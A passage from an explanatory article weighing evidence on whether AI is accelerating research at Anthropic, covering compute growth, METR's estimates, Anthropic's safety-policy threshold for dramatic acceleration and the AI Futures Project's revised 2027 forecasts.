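The result is relevant to whether a fixed stock of chips would hold AI researchers back. If it carried over to all of a company's research, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, and progress would be about 45% faster under Greenblatt's formula. However, better judgment can save only the compute that other experimenters waste. The test also used only eight small problems, so we can't tell from it whether the same judgment works on experiments that require a very large model.

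### Acceleration with growing compute

The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic is fairly strong. The index, the code records and METR's unpublished evidence all support this, and not everyone studying the question expected it. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The evidence is much less clear on whether the acceleration would continue by itself. METR's main estimate compares the average pace before and after October 2025. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change in pace look more likely than a one-time jump, but self-sustaining acceleration requires the pace to keep rising. A single shift to a faster, steady pace could produce the same two averages.

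Anthropic's hardware was also growing throughout. Kwa estimates that tripling a company's compute every year multiplies its research effort by about 1.6 a year, even if AI doesn't make anyone faster. That gain would disappear if hardware stopped growing. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling AI labour on fixed hardware raises research effort by only 46%, so even with research fully automated, r would have to exceed about 1.8 for progress to keep accelerating. In the software records, only the central estimates for language models and SAT solvers are that high.

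None of the published data cover a period in which a company's research compute stayed constant while its models improved. Better records could at least narrow the range. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, the share of a company's research spending that goes to capital rather than staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how a company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. It also gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Records of research compute from before October 2025 would allow a direct test of Tadepalli's explanation. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway.

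### Anthropic's threshold and the revised forecasts

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Faster growth in compute does not count.

The company's own statements moved closer to that threshold during 2026. In April it said that the effect of AI was "well short" of a sustained doubling. In August it said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version of the August report called it plausible that the factor was already above two. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in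 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the statement is partly a forecast. Cotra thinks the observed pace was enough to meet the threshold. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, it may not have been, because AI labour alone would account for less than half of the doubling.

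The same day, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* unanimously forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the update, the earliest individual forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. It is unclear how much of that speed-up came from AI and how much from chips, so the new forecasts are uncertain too.
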